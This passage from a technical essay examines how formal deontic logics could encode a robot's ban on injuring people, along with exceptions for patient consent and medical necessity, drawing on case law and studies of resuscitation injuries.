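Other rule sets produce contradictory obligations, from which everything follows. *Constraints for Input/Output Logics* (2001) therefore adds a consistency check. The program finds each set of norms whose output passes the check but would fail it if any other norm were added. It then computes the output of each set. If there are several sets, the designer again chooses between accepting what one output supports and accepting only what all of them support.

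### The careless blow, computed twice

The designer also has to decide what the output must be consistent with. One option is to check it against the facts, here i.

1. Both norms together give ¬i and m. Since ¬i contradicts i, they fail.
2. The ban alone gives ¬i and fails too.
3. The least-injury duty alone gives m and passes.

The final output is m, and the ban has disappeared. Giving the ban a higher priority would not help, because no set containing it passes.

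The other option is to check only that the obligations are consistent with one another. The two norms pass this check together, so the output contains both ¬i and m. Since i is a fact, the robot has broken the obligation ¬i.

Checking against the facts determines what the robot should do now that the injury has happened, while checking the obligations alone shows which of them it has breached. Makinson and van der Torre suggest that the choice depends on whether the fact can still change. A robot that is squeezing someone's arm can let go, so it needs ¬i in the output as an instruction to stop. Once the arm is bruised, ¬i is useful only as a record of the breach.

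A robot could run both checks and send one result to its planner and the other to its log. The planner should not always use the result that keeps the ban. If a further norm requires the robot to dress the wound it caused, that result also contains the pragmatic oddity, the combined obligation to injure nobody and to dress the wound.

The wording of the least-injury duty also matters here. *Constrained I/O logics* (Parent and van der Torre, 2015) writes Forrester's rule so that gentle killing includes killing. The robot's equivalent is (i, g), where g means "the robot injures a person, but as little as it can".

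| Least-injury duty | Output checked against the facts | Obligations checked alone |
|---|---|---|
| (i, m) | m | ¬i and m |
| (i, g) | g, and therefore i | Two outputs, one with ¬i and one with g |

With g, checking consistency with the facts makes the injury itself obligatory. Checking consistency among the obligations alone splits the norms into two sets, because ¬i and g conflict. Sceptical reasoning, which keeps only what follows from both sets, then yields "either no injury or minimal injury", which is too weak to record the breach.

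### One ban or several

Suppose two bystanders, Ann and Ben, are near the robot, and a single norm forbids it to injure either of them. If the robot injures Ann, the check against the facts removes the whole norm, so nothing in the output forbids injuring Ben. If a separate norm protects each person, the check removes only the ban on injuring Ann.

Makinson and van der Torre use a rule against having a fence or a dog to raise this problem, and ask whether the method is "cutting too deeply". They consider splitting norms like this automatically, but say that doing so looks like hacking and may not suit other examples. A designer of an injury rule should still split such norms. Under Parent's conditions for overriding, however, merging two bans solved the puzzle about gripping a patient's arms, so designers should check a fix from one logic before using it in another.

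### Exceptions and priorities

If consent requires the incision, its norm is (s, i), which conflicts with the ban. As in default logic, there are two results until the designer adds a priority. In their handout, Parent and van der Torre compare whole sets of norms. Set A is at least as good as set B if, for every norm found only in B, some norm found only in A is at least as strong.

The method can let a weak norm defeat a stronger one. In their example, a treatment protocol requires chemotherapy, a weaker norm requires withholding it, and the strongest norm requires that a patient receiving it have a safe white blood cell count. If the count cannot be kept safe, the method produces an obligation to withhold the chemotherapy, as doctors do. Similarly, suppose a surgical robot must not injure people, must operate on consenting patients, and must control any bleeding that surgery causes, with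 these norms ranked from weakest to strongest. If the robot cannot control the bleeding, the method produces an obligation not to operate, provided it lets obligations trigger further norms. Defeasible deontic logic compares conflicting rules one at a time, so the consent rule would defeat the ban on injury.

Writing consent as a mere permission is harder, because a permission adds nothing to the output and so cannot conflict with the ban and remove it. The designer could put the exception into the ban as (¬s, ¬i), "if the person has not consented, do not injure them". But this norm applies only if ¬s follows from the facts. A robot with no information about consent would have no ban, so the program that supplies the facts must add ¬s whenever it finds no record of consent.

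### Proofs that carry their own conditions

*A logic for default deontic reasoning* (Mario Piazza and Andrea Sabatini, December 2025) attaches the conditions and exceptions of norms to the proofs that use them. Each step of a derivation is a sequent, which states that some conclusion follows from some premises. Every sequent also carries two lists, one of formulas that must follow from the premises and one of formulas that must not. Using a norm adds its conditions to the first list and its exceptions to the second. A derivation is a proof only if every step satisfies both lists. For "do not injure anyone, unless they have consented", the exception s (consent) goes on the second list. Once s is a fact, someone can still write out the derivation of the ban, but it no longer counts as a proof.

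Piazza and Sabatini's version of Chisholm's case concerns a manager who ought to review a budget, ought to submit it if she reviews it, and otherwise ought not to submit it. To handle the breach, they require every obligation to be consistent with the facts. If the manager does not review the budget, it can be proved that she ought not to submit it. Her duty to review it can be proved only when the list of facts is empty, and the two obligations cannot be combined. Gentle killing works the same way. The duty to be gentle can be proved given a killing, and the ban on killing can be proved given no facts.

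The third case has an exception instead of a breach. One ought not to kill a dog, but one ought to kill it if it is attacking a child. Piazza and Sabatini compare the two norms and add the more specific condition, that the dog is attacking a child, to the general ban's list of excluded conditions. One then cannot prove the ban for a dog that is attacking a child, but can still prove it for a dog not known to be attacking anyone.

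A broken ban and an overridden ban therefore both disappear once the facts are added, although only the broken ban involves a wrong. The lists still show which case occurred, because the broken ban fails by contradicting the facts and the overridden ban fails because its exception applies. A monitor could record which check failed.

The ban can also stay in force if the designer leaves out the requirement of consistency with the facts. Piazza and Sabatini do this in an example where one ought not to double-park, and anyone who double-parks when they ought not to must pay a fine. The second norm uses the ban as a premise, so the ban must remain in force after the breach. A hospital could use the same pattern for a duty to report wrongful injuries. With consent on the ban's excluded list, a report would be required for a careless blow but not for an incision the patient had agreed to. However,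 the pragmatic oddity returns, because the system can combine the ban with the duty to report.

Another of their rules derives an explicit permission from an exception, which would give the surgical robot a strong permission to operate. But the system is credulous, so an obligation is provable if any extension contains it. Piazza and Sabatini argue that sceptical reasoning would discard viable obligations too early. Their argument is reasonable for someone thinking through a dilemma, but a robot should not cut a person based on one extension when another forbids it.

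They also offer an optional rule for reasoning about means. If one ought not to pollute, and cycling avoids pollution, then one ought to cycle. Dennis and Perea del Olmo, in *A Defeasible Logic Implementation of Ethical Reasoning*, wanted a similar rule after their program could not infer a duty to introduce vaccine passports from a duty to enable travel. The rule is too strong for the injury ban. Switching the robot off also avoids injury, so the rule would imply that the robot ought to be off unless another norm requires it to be on.

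### Which inferences each system allows

Parent and van der Torre (2017), in *Detachment in Normative Systems*, survey the patterns of inference behind these differences. Three matter most for the ban on injury. *Strengthening* extends a ban to more specific circumstances, such as the night shift. *Violation detection* keeps an obligation in force when the facts include its breach. *Weakening*, or closure under consequence, derives "do not injure Ann" from "injure neither Ann nor Ben". The results for the systems covered so far are as follows.

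| System | Strengthening | Violation detection | Weakening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classical ranking | Not automatically | No | Yes |
| Defeasible deontic logic | Unless another rule blocks it | Yes | No |
| Default logic | Unless facts or other defaults block it | No | Yes |
| Input/output, checked against facts | Unless facts or other norms block it | No | Yes |
| Input/output, obligations checked alone | Unless other norms block it | Unless other norms block it | Yes |
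| Annotated sequents | Unless a check fails | Only without the check against the facts | Yes |

The "no" for the classical ranking is less serious than the others because only O(¬i/i) is false there. The unconditional O¬i is still true, so the injury still counts as a breach.

Parent and van der Torre consider violation detection essential, because an obligation that nobody can violate is not a real obligation. They are willing to give up weakening, which is dangerous when obligations conflict. Suppose a robot ought to cut and ought not to cut. Weakening the duty to cut gives "cut or hit the nurse". Combining this with the duty not to cut gives "do not cut, and hit the nurse", which weakens to "hit the nurse". A ban on contradictory obligations would not stop this, because no formula in the derivation is contradictory. Constrained input/output logic blocks the derivation because it never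 combines norms from different acceptable sets.

Weakening in input/output logic does not apply facts to obligations. If "crushing a hand is an injury" is included only as a fact, the program cannot derive a ban on crushing hands from the ban on injury. As in defeasible deontic logic, it can still reject a plan whose predicted facts include a crushed hand. Default logic derives the ban on crushing hands directly, because its extensions contain both facts and obligations.

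In another pattern, *reinstatement*, a ban applies again when the duty that overrode it goes unfulfilled. In the survey's example, you may not take a child's bike, but if a neighbour collapses, you ought to take it and fetch help. If you are not going to fetch help, the ban applies again. Similarly, suppose a patient's consent requires the robot to make an incision and remove the appendix, but the robot has found that it cannot remove the appendix. Checking against the facts eliminates the consent norm and restores the ban, so the robot ought not to cut. Checking the obligations alone, with priority for consent, still leaves it obliged to cut and remove the appendix.

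## Encoding consent

So far, consent has been a single letter, s, that is either true or false. A working rule must also specify how consent changes the ban on injury, which injuries it covers, and what happens when a patient withdraws it. A brief search found no published formal treatment of consent to surgery or of norms for surgical robots. The closest work concerns information: *Expressing and Executing Informed Consent Permissions Using SWRL* (2021) aims to write the permissions in research consent forms as rules that software can run, and *ACTORS* (2013) has rules for who may see a patient's health records. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in Surgery* (2020) raises the question of whether a surgical robot can refuse to operate but does not formalize it. A designer therefore has to combine general-purpose logics with what lawyers and doctors have written about consent.

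### What consent changes

*When Exceptions are the Norm*, a study of consent for robots by Sarathy, Arnold and Scheutz (2019), cites the Roman maxim that "to a willing person no injury is done". Taken literally, the maxim makes consent part of the definition of injury. American law has not settled whether lack of consent is part of the definition of battery, the wrong of harmful contact, or whether consent is a defence to it. According to Geisinger, in *Does Saying "Yes" Always Make It Right?*, earlier editions of the Restatement of Torts, an influential summary of the case law, included lack of consent in the definition, but the third edition takes no position. The difference matters in court because claimants normally have to prove the elements of a wrong, while defendants have to prove a defence.

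Writing consent into the definition of injury causes two problems in a derivation. Let d stand for "the robot damages the person's body", s for "the person consents" and i for "the person is injured", and define injury by the rule d, ¬s ⇒ i. When the robot makes an incision the person agreed to, i does not follow, which lifts the duty to injure as little as possible along with the ban on injury. If the robot cuts a stranger whose consent nobody has recorded either way, ¬s is not among the facts, so the rule does not classify the cut as an injury. Treating consent as an exception to the ban avoids both problems.

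The third option is to treat consent as a waiver. *Understanding Privacy by Formalizing It* (2026) sets out the American jurist Wesley Hohfeld's distinctions between several things that lawyers call rights. If Ann has a claim against someone, that person owes her a duty, while a power lets her change other people's duties. On this view, the robot (or the hospital that runs it) owes Ann a duty not to cut her, and she uses a power to remove that duty when she consents. The ALI Adviser's *Restatement of the Law, Torts* likewise describes consent as a power to let someone cross the boundaries of one's private domain.

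A waiver adds a step before the exception. A rule derives s from something the patient does, and s then lifts the ban. This step shows whose consent counts. Ann's signature cannot waive Ben's claim or duties that the robot does not owe to her, such as a duty to the hospital not to operate on emergency power. Ann may also be unable to waive some duties that protect her. Sarathy and colleagues give the example of Massachusetts, where consent is no defence to assault with a dangerous weapon. *Do not harm* argues that a patient's consent does not justify a harmful intervention that serves no health purpose. A designer who agrees can add "without a medical purpose, do not injure" and rank it above consent.

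A power is also different from a permission, because someone can have a power without permission to use it, as *Reflections on the design, applications and implementations of the normative specification language* (2025) explains in discussing the language eFLINT. If Ann promised her family not to have the operation, signing the form breaks her promise but still lifts the ban. Consent can therefore be valid even when giving it is prohibited.

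### Which kind of rule

Governatori and colleagues compare several ways to write an exception, using the example of a ban on U-turns at traffic lights and a sign that permits them. If the designer encodes the sign as an obligation that overrides the ban, every driver who sees it must make a U-turn. The rule s ⇒ Oi has the same fault, because it makes i obligatory when it should only be permitted.

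1. The patient has consented, so the rule is applicable.
2. Its attacker is the ban on injury.
3. The rule beats the ban, so Oi follows.

The robot is now obliged to cut, even if the surgeon decides against the operation. But it has no explicit (strong) permission to cut, because in this logic an obligation does not imply one. A robot that acts only on explicit permissions could not fulfil this obligation.

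| How the designer writes consent | Injury forbidden after consent? | Explicitly permitted? | Obligatory? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban limited to people without consent: ¬s ⇒ O¬i | No | No | No |
| Defeater: s ⇝ i | No | Only if the designer counts defeaters as permissions | No |
| Permissive rule above the ban: s ⇒ Pi | No | Yes | No |
| Obligation rule above the ban: s ⇒ Oi | No | No | Yes |

The limited ban gives only a weak permission and, as in input/output logic, does not protect anyone whose lack of consent is unrecorded. Ciabattoni and colleagues warn that an agent should not act merely because no prohibition follows.

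A defeater, written ⇝ here, blocks the ban unless the ban ranks above it. Governatori and colleagues also let designers derive strong permissions from defeaters, but Pi then follows only if the defeater ranks above the ban. Used this way, a defeater behaves much like a permissive rule.

An explicit permission is useful partly because other rules can refer to it. Governatori and Mullins give an example about people who live in Italy and are exempt from Italian tax on their worldwide income. Those exempt under a tax treaty have a strong permission not to pay, while anyone exempt for another reason has to declare where they do pay. A hospital could similarly require a report whenever a robot cuts someone under only a weak permission, since the most likely explanation is a gap in the rules.

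Governatori and Mullins also argue that when two norms conflict and nothing resolves this, both courses of action are permitted, because a judge has to reach a decision. A robot can instead put down the scalpel and call someone, so it should not treat contradictory orders as permission to cut.

Permissive rules, unlike defeaters, can list permissions in order of preference. With h for keyhole surgery and o for open surgery, the rule s ⇒ P(h ⊙ o) permits keyhole surgery or, failing that, open surgery. However, the program considers o only after refuting the permission for h. If scar tissue makes keyhole surgery impossible but no rule forbids it, h remains permitted and the robot never gets permission for o. The designer has to add the rule "if there is heavy scarring, do not attempt keyhole surgery" and rank it above the consent rule.

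Some rule languages make it easy to encode consent as an obligation by mistake. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules* (2023) uses the pattern "if, then, unless, in which case". For example, a care robot should open the curtains if the user asks, unless the user is undressed, in which case it should refuse and explain why. Someone using this pattern for surgery could write "do not injure the patient, unless they consent, in which case make the incision". Putting a sentence that is always true after "in which case" removes the obligation to make the incision, but leaves only a weak permission.

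### How one consent can permit any injury

If a doctor tells a patient "you may have a local or a general anaesthetic", the patient may choose either. This follows from free choice permission, P(p ∨ q) → (Pp ∧ Pq), where ∨ means "or". Governatori and Rotolo (2019), in *Is Free Choice Permission Admissible in Classical Deontic Logic?*, show what happens when a logic combines this principle with closure under consequence. Let a stand for "the robot makes the agreed incision" and b for "the robot burns the patient".

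1. Pa (the patient has consented to the incision)
2. a → (a ∨ b) (a theorem)
3. P(a ∨ b) (from 1 and 2, by closure)
4. Pb (from 3, by free choice)

Consent to an incision therefore permits a burn, and the same steps would permit removing a kidney. The proof works even if the logic does not define permission in terms of obligation.

The derivation fails because it switches between two meanings of "permitted". Line 3 is reasonable if a permission means that at least one way of doing the thing is acceptable, but line 4 is reasonable only if it means that every way is acceptable.

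The "every way" reading does not solve the problem. An incision is logically equivalent to "an incision with a burn or an incision without one", so free choice turns consent to the incision into permission for an incision with a burn. Ciabattoni and colleagues list this kind of result among the unwanted consequences of adding free choice to the classical ranking logics. Dropping closure under consequence does not block this inference, because it needs only logical equivalence.

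Governatori and Rotolo add the condition that an option in a strong permission becomes separately permitted only if no obligation forbids it. If one option is forbidden, the permission applies to the remaining options. Suppose a patient agrees to surgery on either knee, but not on both in one day. With unrestricted free choice, once the robot has started on the left knee, operating on the right is both permitted and forbidden. With the added condition, operating on the right is only forbidden, and this ban yields an explicit permission to operate on the left.

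The guard works only if the bans are complete. If no rule forbids an incision that also bruises the patient, consent to the incision becomes an explicit permission for the bruise as well.

Defeasible deontic logic blocks these proofs because a ∨ b is not a literal. But the rule s ⇒ Pi still permits every injury, since i covers burns as well as incisions. The narrower rule s ⇒ Pa permits only incisions, but the program does not detect a conflict between Pa and O¬i. The ban on injury therefore stays in force, and every operation violates it again because an incision is an injury. Similarly, Governatori and Mullins add a permission to camp on Tuesdays to a law against camping at any time, and conclude that nobody then has an obligation not to camp on Tuesday. But the general ban remains in force, and a monitor that checks only for camping would report people who camp on Tuesday.

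The designer can solve this by splitting the ban. Let x stand for "the robot causes an injury other than the agreed incision".

- Incision ban: ⇒ O¬a
- Ban on other injuries: ⇒ O¬x
- Consent rule: s ⇒ Pa, ranked above the incision ban
- Classification rule: a burn is an injury other than the agreed incision, so b establishes x

Suppose the robot makes the agreed incision but also burns the patient, so the facts are s, a and b.

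1. The consent rule beats the incision ban, so Pa follows.
2. The burn establishes x.
3. No rule permits x, so O¬x follows and the burn is a violation.

A different operation also counts as x, and so should any damage that the robot cannot match to the agreed incision. The least-injury duty now needs separate rules for a and x.

Consent can also run out. Governatori and Rotolo note that permission to eat one cookie is not permission to eat several, but they leave this problem to other logics. In the rules above, s remains true after the operation, so the robot would still be permitted to repeat the incision the next day. The designer needs a rule that ends the consent when the procedure is over.

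### Missing and invalid consent

The ban stays in force if nothing establishes s, as with the lost consent form. A designer who wants fewer interruptions might add the rule ⇒ s, which presumes consent unless someone refuses. Suppose the designer keeps the original consent rule, s ⇒ Pi, and the robot's arm then hits a bystander.

1. The bystander has not refused anything, so s follows.
2. The consent rule is now applicable and beats the ban, so Pi follows.
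3. The program refutes O¬i and records no violation.

The presumption makes a careless blow count as permitted. *ACTORS* describes a safer kind of automatic consent. Patients can save a preference that lets their own doctor see their records without asking each time, and can withdraw it later. This is safer because the patient chooses the default and it covers only certain requests.

A signed form does not prove that consent is valid. Under the statute in Justia's *2020 Georgia Code* (2020), consent generally rules out a tort only if it is free, comes from a sound mind and does not result from fraud. *The Axiom of Consent* (2026) adds that a record of consent does not show that the person was informed. A designer can write the rule that derives s to require all of these conditions, or let the signature establish s unless there is evidence against it. Requiring the conditions will delay some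 operations because of incomplete paperwork. But a robot would have difficulty noticing that a relative had pressured a patient into signing, so it is better to require a person to confirm that nobody did.

The robot may still rely on a convincing forgery. Sarathy and colleagues call this apparent consent, when the person has not consented but the actor reasonably believes they have. In their account, the act is still morally wrong, though the law may excuse the actor. *Consent as a Foundation for Responsible Autonomy* (2022) draws a related distinction between wrongdoing, which depends on whether the person consented, and culpability, which depends on what the actor believed. Representing both requires one propositional letter for consent and another for evidence of consent. The planner can then act on the evidence, and the log can record a violation if the hospital later discovers the forgery.

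Refusals need the opposite presumption, so a robot's rules should treat a refusal as valid until someone shows that it has lapsed. In the Canadian case *Malette v. Shulman* (1990), a doctor gave a patient blood transfusions to save her life despite a card refusing them, because he doubted that the card expressed her current view. The trial judge awarded her $20,000 for battery, and the Court of Appeal upheld the award. A robot that followed only refusals "confirmed as current" would make the same mistake as the doctor.

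### Withdrawal during an operation

Patients can withdraw consent at any time, and *The ethics of forgoing life-sustaining treatment* argues that doctors may continue a treatment only while the patient continues to consent. In defeasible deontic logic, no rule can remove a fact, so the designer should enter the signature, rather than consent itself, as a fact. One rule should then derive consent (s) from the signature, and a stronger rule should derive ¬s from a withdrawal.

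Suppose a robot makes an incision at 10:00 under local anaesthetic, and at 10:05 the patient tells it to stop. If the program runs again on all the facts, it derives O¬a instead of s, and the log shows the 10:00 incision as a violation. To prevent this, the monitor has to record the time of each act and check the act against the consent in force at that moment.

Deciding what the robot should do next is harder. It can continue the procedure, stitch the wound closed or leave it open. The first two involve piercing tissue, so without consent the bans apply to both. Leaving the wound open requires no action, and the base prohibition does not cover inaction, so a planner that minimises violations will leave the patient bleeding.

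*What do international ethics guidelines say*, a review of guidelines for medical research, describes a better procedure. Staff must act on a withdrawal of consent immediately, but if stopping abruptly could be hazardous, they must explain the risk and ask for consent to continue. This procedure translates into three rules for the robot.

- If the patient withdraws consent, stop cutting.
- If the wound is open, explain the danger and ask whether to close it.
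- If the patient agrees, closing the wound is permitted.

The permission in the last rule must rank above the ban on stitching. A sedated patient who mumbles "stop" may not be able to validly withdraw consent, but pausing briefly to check is usually safer than ignoring them.

The procedure fails if the patient cannot answer or is losing blood too quickly to discuss it. The consent form can cover this case by including a separate consent, given before the operation, to close the wound if the operation stops early. If the rules give that consent its own letter, it remains in force when the patient withdraws from the rest of the operation, unless they refuse the closing as well. If nobody asked for it beforehand and the patient can no longer answer, consent cannot justify the stitches, and the robot has to rely on the necessity exception.

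## Encoding necessity

A person whose heart has stopped cannot consent, so only necessity can justify the injuries a rescue robot causes by giving chest compressions. Van Wijck, Prins and colleagues (2024), in *Rib fractures and other injuries after cardiopulmonary resuscitation for non-traumatic cardiac arrest*, pooled 60 studies with 12,110 patients and found that 55% had at least one broken rib (95% confidence interval 48–62%). The rate varied a lot between studies. One of them, *Cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR) complications encountered in forensic autopsy cases* by Deliliga, Chatzinikolaou and colleagues (2019), found broken ribs in only 26.7% of 88 autopsies. Even at that rate, a robot that starts compressions can foresee that it may break a rib, so the necessity exception must cover foreseeable injuries.

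### The legal conditions

Section 3.02 of the American Law Institute's *Model Penal Code* (1985), a template for American legislatures, justifies conduct that the actor "believes to be necessary" to avoid harm to anyone. The harm avoided must be greater than the harm that the broken law is meant to prevent. The section does not mention imminence, but Hawaii's version, *Choice of evils* in the Hawaii Revised Statutes, requires the harm to be imminent. Section 34 of the German Criminal Code, translated in the University of Nottingham's *Necessity*, is stricter. The danger must be imminent and impossible to avert in any other way, and the protected interest must "substantially" outweigh the one that the act harms.

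The rule set asks for a "much greater" harm, which is closer to the German wording. Three letters cover the conditions.

- e: a person faces imminent serious harm
- n: no milder means would avert it
- v: the harm averted is much greater than the injury

The necessity rule is then e, n, v ⇒ Pi, ranked above the ban on injury. If all three conditions are among the facts, the rule overrides the ban and Pi follows; otherwise the ban stands. As with consent, the letter i covers too much. The rule would also permit a robot to elbow a nurse in the face while giving compressions, so a finished version needs a separate letter for injuries caused by the compressions.

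Imminence determines when the permission ends. In a Hawaii case from 2000, a man accused of physically abusing his wife argued that he was protecting her from marijuana. He had already thrown the marijuana over a railing, so no imminent harm remained. Similarly, e stops being true when the patient's heart restarts. It is worth keeping both e and n, although one could argue that n makes e unnecessary because a distant danger usually leaves time for something milder. A robot can check whether a heart has stopped much more easily than it can rule out every alternative.

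A milder means counts only if it works. Good chest compressions push the chest down at least 5 cm, so pressing half as deep doesn't qualify. Manual compressions by a nurse might. Van Wijck and colleagues found that the risk of injury was 1.36 times as high with mechanical assistance as with manual compressions alone. Most of their studies were observational, so the difference may partly reflect which patients got the machine, but a robot next to a trained nurse should probably let the nurse do the compressions.

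The condition n cannot require certainty either. Hawaii's official commentary discusses a crew that throws passengers off an overloaded boat when, for all they know, a rescue ship is about to arrive. It argues that any defence based on a threat has to rely on probabilities, since nobody can be certain that a raised knife will come down.

The judge or jury, not the actor, decides which harm is greater, according to Carolina Academic Press' *Understanding Criminal Law* (2022). A robot's sensors and planner can supply e and n, but people should settle the comparison behind v before the robot is near a patient.

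The Model Penal Code also withdraws the general defence when the law already has a defence for the specific situation. In 1999, a Hawaii appeals court held that a defendant could not rely on the choice of evils defence because the code's rules on self-defence covered the case. A rule set encodes this by giving specific rules priority over the necessity rule. A rule requiring the robot to respect a patient's refusal of resuscitation has to override the necessity rule, or the robot will repeat the doctor's mistake in *Malette v. Shulman*.

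### When the robot caused the emergency

Under the Model Penal Code, people who recklessly or negligently caused the emergency cannot use the necessity defence against charges that require only recklessness or negligence. The obvious way to encode this rule is to add a fourth condition, that the robot did not carelessly cause the danger.

This translation is dangerous. Suppose a care robot bumps into a patient, who starts to fall. The fourth condition fails, so the necessity rule does not apply, and the ban forbids the robot from catching the patient with a grip that would bruise the patient's arm. A planner that counts only the injuries its next action would cause will let the patient fall.

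The Code avoids this problem because courts apply it after the act, when they only have to decide whom to punish. A robot's rules also have to guide its next action. The designer should therefore leave fault out of the necessity rule and treat the careless bump as a separate violation. The robot is then allowed to catch the patient, and the log still records the bump as a violation.

### Permission or obligation

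The rule set did not specify whether necessity permits an injury or requires it. The Model Penal Code only makes the conduct "justifiable", but a rescue robot that is only permitted to give chest compressions may also do nothing.

The rule e, n, v ⇒ Oi would make breaking ribs a duty. By Van Wijck and colleagues' figures, about 45% of patients are resuscitated without breaking any ribs, so a robot could violate this rule by resuscitating a patient well. The compressions should be obligatory and the injury permitted. Let c stand for "the robot gives chest compressions".

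- Rescue rule: e, n, v ⇒ Oc
- Necessity rule: e, n, v ⇒ Pi, ranked above the ban

A robot that acts only on explicit permissions also needs a rule for Pc.

The duty should probably cover fewer situations than the permission. A duty would force the robot to start even when its sensor reading is doubtful or a nurse is already on the way, whereas a permission would let it wait. Designers could require the robot to respond to a few emergencies, such as cardiac arrest, for which they have thoroughly tested its response, and merely permit it to respond to others.

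### A conflict with no stated priority

Suppose a hospital forbids its robots to give chest compressions because these can break ribs. Later, somebody adds a duty to rescue but forgets to specify which rule takes priority.

- Compression ban: ⇒ O¬c
- Rescue rule: e ⇒ Oc

A patient's heart stops, so e is a fact.

*Must the robot give compressions?*

1. The rescue rule is applicable.
2. Its attacker, the compression ban, is applicable too.
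3. No rule beats the ban, so the program refutes Oc.

*Are compressions forbidden?*

1. The compression ban is applicable.
2. Its attacker, the rescue rule, is applicable too.
3. No rule beats the rescue rule, so the program refutes O¬c.

Giving compressions and standing by are therefore both weakly permitted. Governatori and colleagues get the same result for a park where one rule prohibits vehicles from entering and another requires them to enter during an emergency.

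If a robot does whatever is not forbidden, the decision now falls to its planner. A robot whose mission is to deliver linen will do so while the patient dies, and its log will show no violation. The gap can also lead to injury. If the robot has a duty to rescue one person but can do so only by injuring another, whom a ban protects, it may injure the second person although nobody decided that the rescue was worth the injury. A robot that needs explicit permission would stand by in both cases.

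Governatori and Mullins prefer that the logic permit both options for judges, but they also consider two other answers: neither option is permitted, or the logic gives no answer. For a robot, permitting neither would put the conflict in the log, but it would also make every option a violation, leaving the planner no guidance. If the logic gives no answer, the robot could call a human before a scheduled operation, but that may be too slow when a patient's heart has stopped. Somebody therefore has to set the priority between the rules in advance. A program can help find missing priorities by listing every test case in which opposing rules are both applicable and neither outranks the other. This distinguishes weak permissions that come from a conflict from those that exist because no rule covers the act.

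The program detected this conflict only because c appears in both rules. If the hospital has the usual ban on injury instead, the program derives both Oc and O¬i, just as it would derive both duties for a company that had promised the same ship to two customers. Standing by then certainly breaks one duty, while pressing breaks the other about 60% of the time, according to Van Wijck and colleagues' figure for injuries of any kind. A planner that minimises expected violations would press. That is the right choice, but the reasoning is bad because the planner would make the same calculation if the duty were to fetch somebody a blanket.

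### What a justified injury leaves owing

In *Euthanasia and the Right to Life*, Joel Feinberg describes a backpacker caught in a blizzard. The backpacker breaks into a locked cabin, shelters there for three days, eats the owner's food and burns the furniture to keep warm. Almost everyone would agree that this is justified and that the backpacker owes the owner compensation. Feinberg concludes that the owner's right was in force all along, since otherwise there would be nothing to compensate.

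Feinberg describes such cases using a distinction from Thomson (1976), *Self-Defense and Rights*. Infringing a right means acting against it, and violating a right means infringing it wrongly. The backpacker infringed the owner's right without violating it.

On the opposing view, a justified act breaches nothing. In one version, the owner's full right is that nobody may enter except in an emergency, with all the other exceptions spelled out too. Feinberg objects that paying the owner would then be charity or sympathy, when it is much more like repaying a debt. A defender could answer that the full right includes a right to payment after emergency use. That explains the compensation, but the complete statement of the right, which Feinberg already expects to fill a book, must then also list everything owed afterwards.

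W. D. Ross's theory of prima facie duties lies somewhere in between. On this theory, the backpacker had a prima facie duty to stay out but no actual duty to do so. But Ross thought that people who rightly break a promise should make it up to the person they promised, so an overridden duty can still have consequences.

Courts have faced the same question. In November 1905, a storm kept the steamship Reynolds at a dock in Duluth after it had unloaded. The crew kept replacing the ropes as they wore through, and the ship pounded the dock, causing $500 of damage. In *Vincent v. Lake Erie Transp. Co.* (1910), the Minnesota Supreme Court agreed that holding on was prudent but still made the shipowner pay, because the crew had deliberately saved the ship at the dock's expense. The dissent argued that a careful crew was not at fault, so the damage was an accident and the dock owner had to bear it.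 Under the Model Penal Code, a justification removes the crime but leaves any civil claim intact.

The backpacker and the shipowner saved themselves by damaging someone else's property, whereas the robot broke the ribs of the patient it was saving. The argument for compensating that patient is weak, although the hospital should still treat the ribs and tell the patient how they broke. The argument is much stronger for a bystander whose wrist the robot breaks while clearing a path to the patient. Feinberg and Thomson think that a person who kills an attacker in self-defence owes the attacker's heirs nothing. But if the attacker has tied a child to the front of a tank and the defender has to blow up the tank, the defender does owe the child's parents something.

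### Writing each view as rules

To encode the view that a justified act breaches nothing, the program needs only the ban and the necessity rule. After the chest compressions break a rib, it derives Pi, refutes O¬i and derives nothing further.

To encode the view that something is still owed after a justified injury, a designer might try the chain ⇒ O(¬i ⊗ compensate). This fails because, as with consent, the program never reaches the second link once an exception has lifted the ban, so a justified injury never leads to compensation. The chain therefore gives the same result as the dissent in the Duluth case. The remaining duties need their own rules, triggered by the injury rather than by a breach.

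- If the robot has injured someone, it must get them treated.
- If the robot has injured someone, it must report the injury.
- If the robot has injured one person to rescue another, the hospital must compensate the injured person.

The log can also record infringements if the monitor runs the program a second time without the necessity rule. An injury that is forbidden only in the second run infringed a right but did not violate any.

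| Case | Forbidden under all the rules? | Forbidden without the necessity rule? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incision with consent | No | No | Neither |
| Compressions that break a rib | No | Yes | Infringement |
| Careless blow | Yes | Yes | Violation |

If the hospital also has a rule for restraining attackers, that rule should stay in the second run, so that a restrained attacker does not appear as someone whose right the robot infringed.

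A practical argument for owing less is that duties owed after a rescue can discourage the rescue itself. Deliliga and colleagues note that bystanders may hold back from resuscitating people for fear of being sued. A planner that counts the duties to treat, report and compensate against doing chest compressions will likewise be less likely to choose them, so its designers should exclude those duties from its decision whether to rescue.

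### Whether the exception swallows the ban

Suppose the clause requires every injury that averts more harm than it causes, even if only slightly more. The ban still forbids injuries that avert less harm than they cause. A robot that had no ban and simply minimised total harm would act the same way in both cases, so the ban makes a difference only when an injury would avert exactly as much harm as it causes.

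Adding conditions does not solve this. The intensive care robot could kill one patient for organs that would save five. The five are about to die, no other organs are available, and five deaths are much worse than one. All of e, n and v hold, so the robot may kill the patient. Hawaii's commentary comes close to accepting this reasoning. It assumes that all lives have equal value, infers that saving more of them justifies killing fewer, and approves of the crew that threw passengers overboard.

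The Model Penal Code influenced 34 state criminal codes, but Hoffheimer's *Codifying Necessity* reports that the federal government and most states have refused to enact any general necessity defence, and that the other states restrict it heavily.

One way to restrict necessity is a closed list of grounds. Hawaii has one for prisoners who escape. To claim necessity, they must have faced a threat of death, serious injury or sexual attack, with no useful way to complain and no time to go to court. They must also have used no force against innocent people and have reported to the authorities once safe. A robot's list could allow chest compressions for cardiac arrest and a firm grip when someone falls. Each entry is easy to test, and the list would exclude organ harvesting. The duty to report should be a separate rule, because a robot deciding whether to act cannot yet have reported anything.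 However, the list will miss some emergencies. A robot might leave a person in a burning room because the list doesn't cover dislocating a shoulder while pulling someone out. This is probably acceptable for a robot that works on one ward, but a rescue robot meets too many kinds of disaster.

A threshold like the German one leaves the clause open but requires a bigger benefit. If a killing is justified only when it saves at least ten times as many lives as it takes, the organ plan fails, but a plan that kills one person to save eleven still passes. The threshold also rules out some injuries that most people would accept, such as bruising a patient's arm to prevent a moderately worse bruise on the hip.

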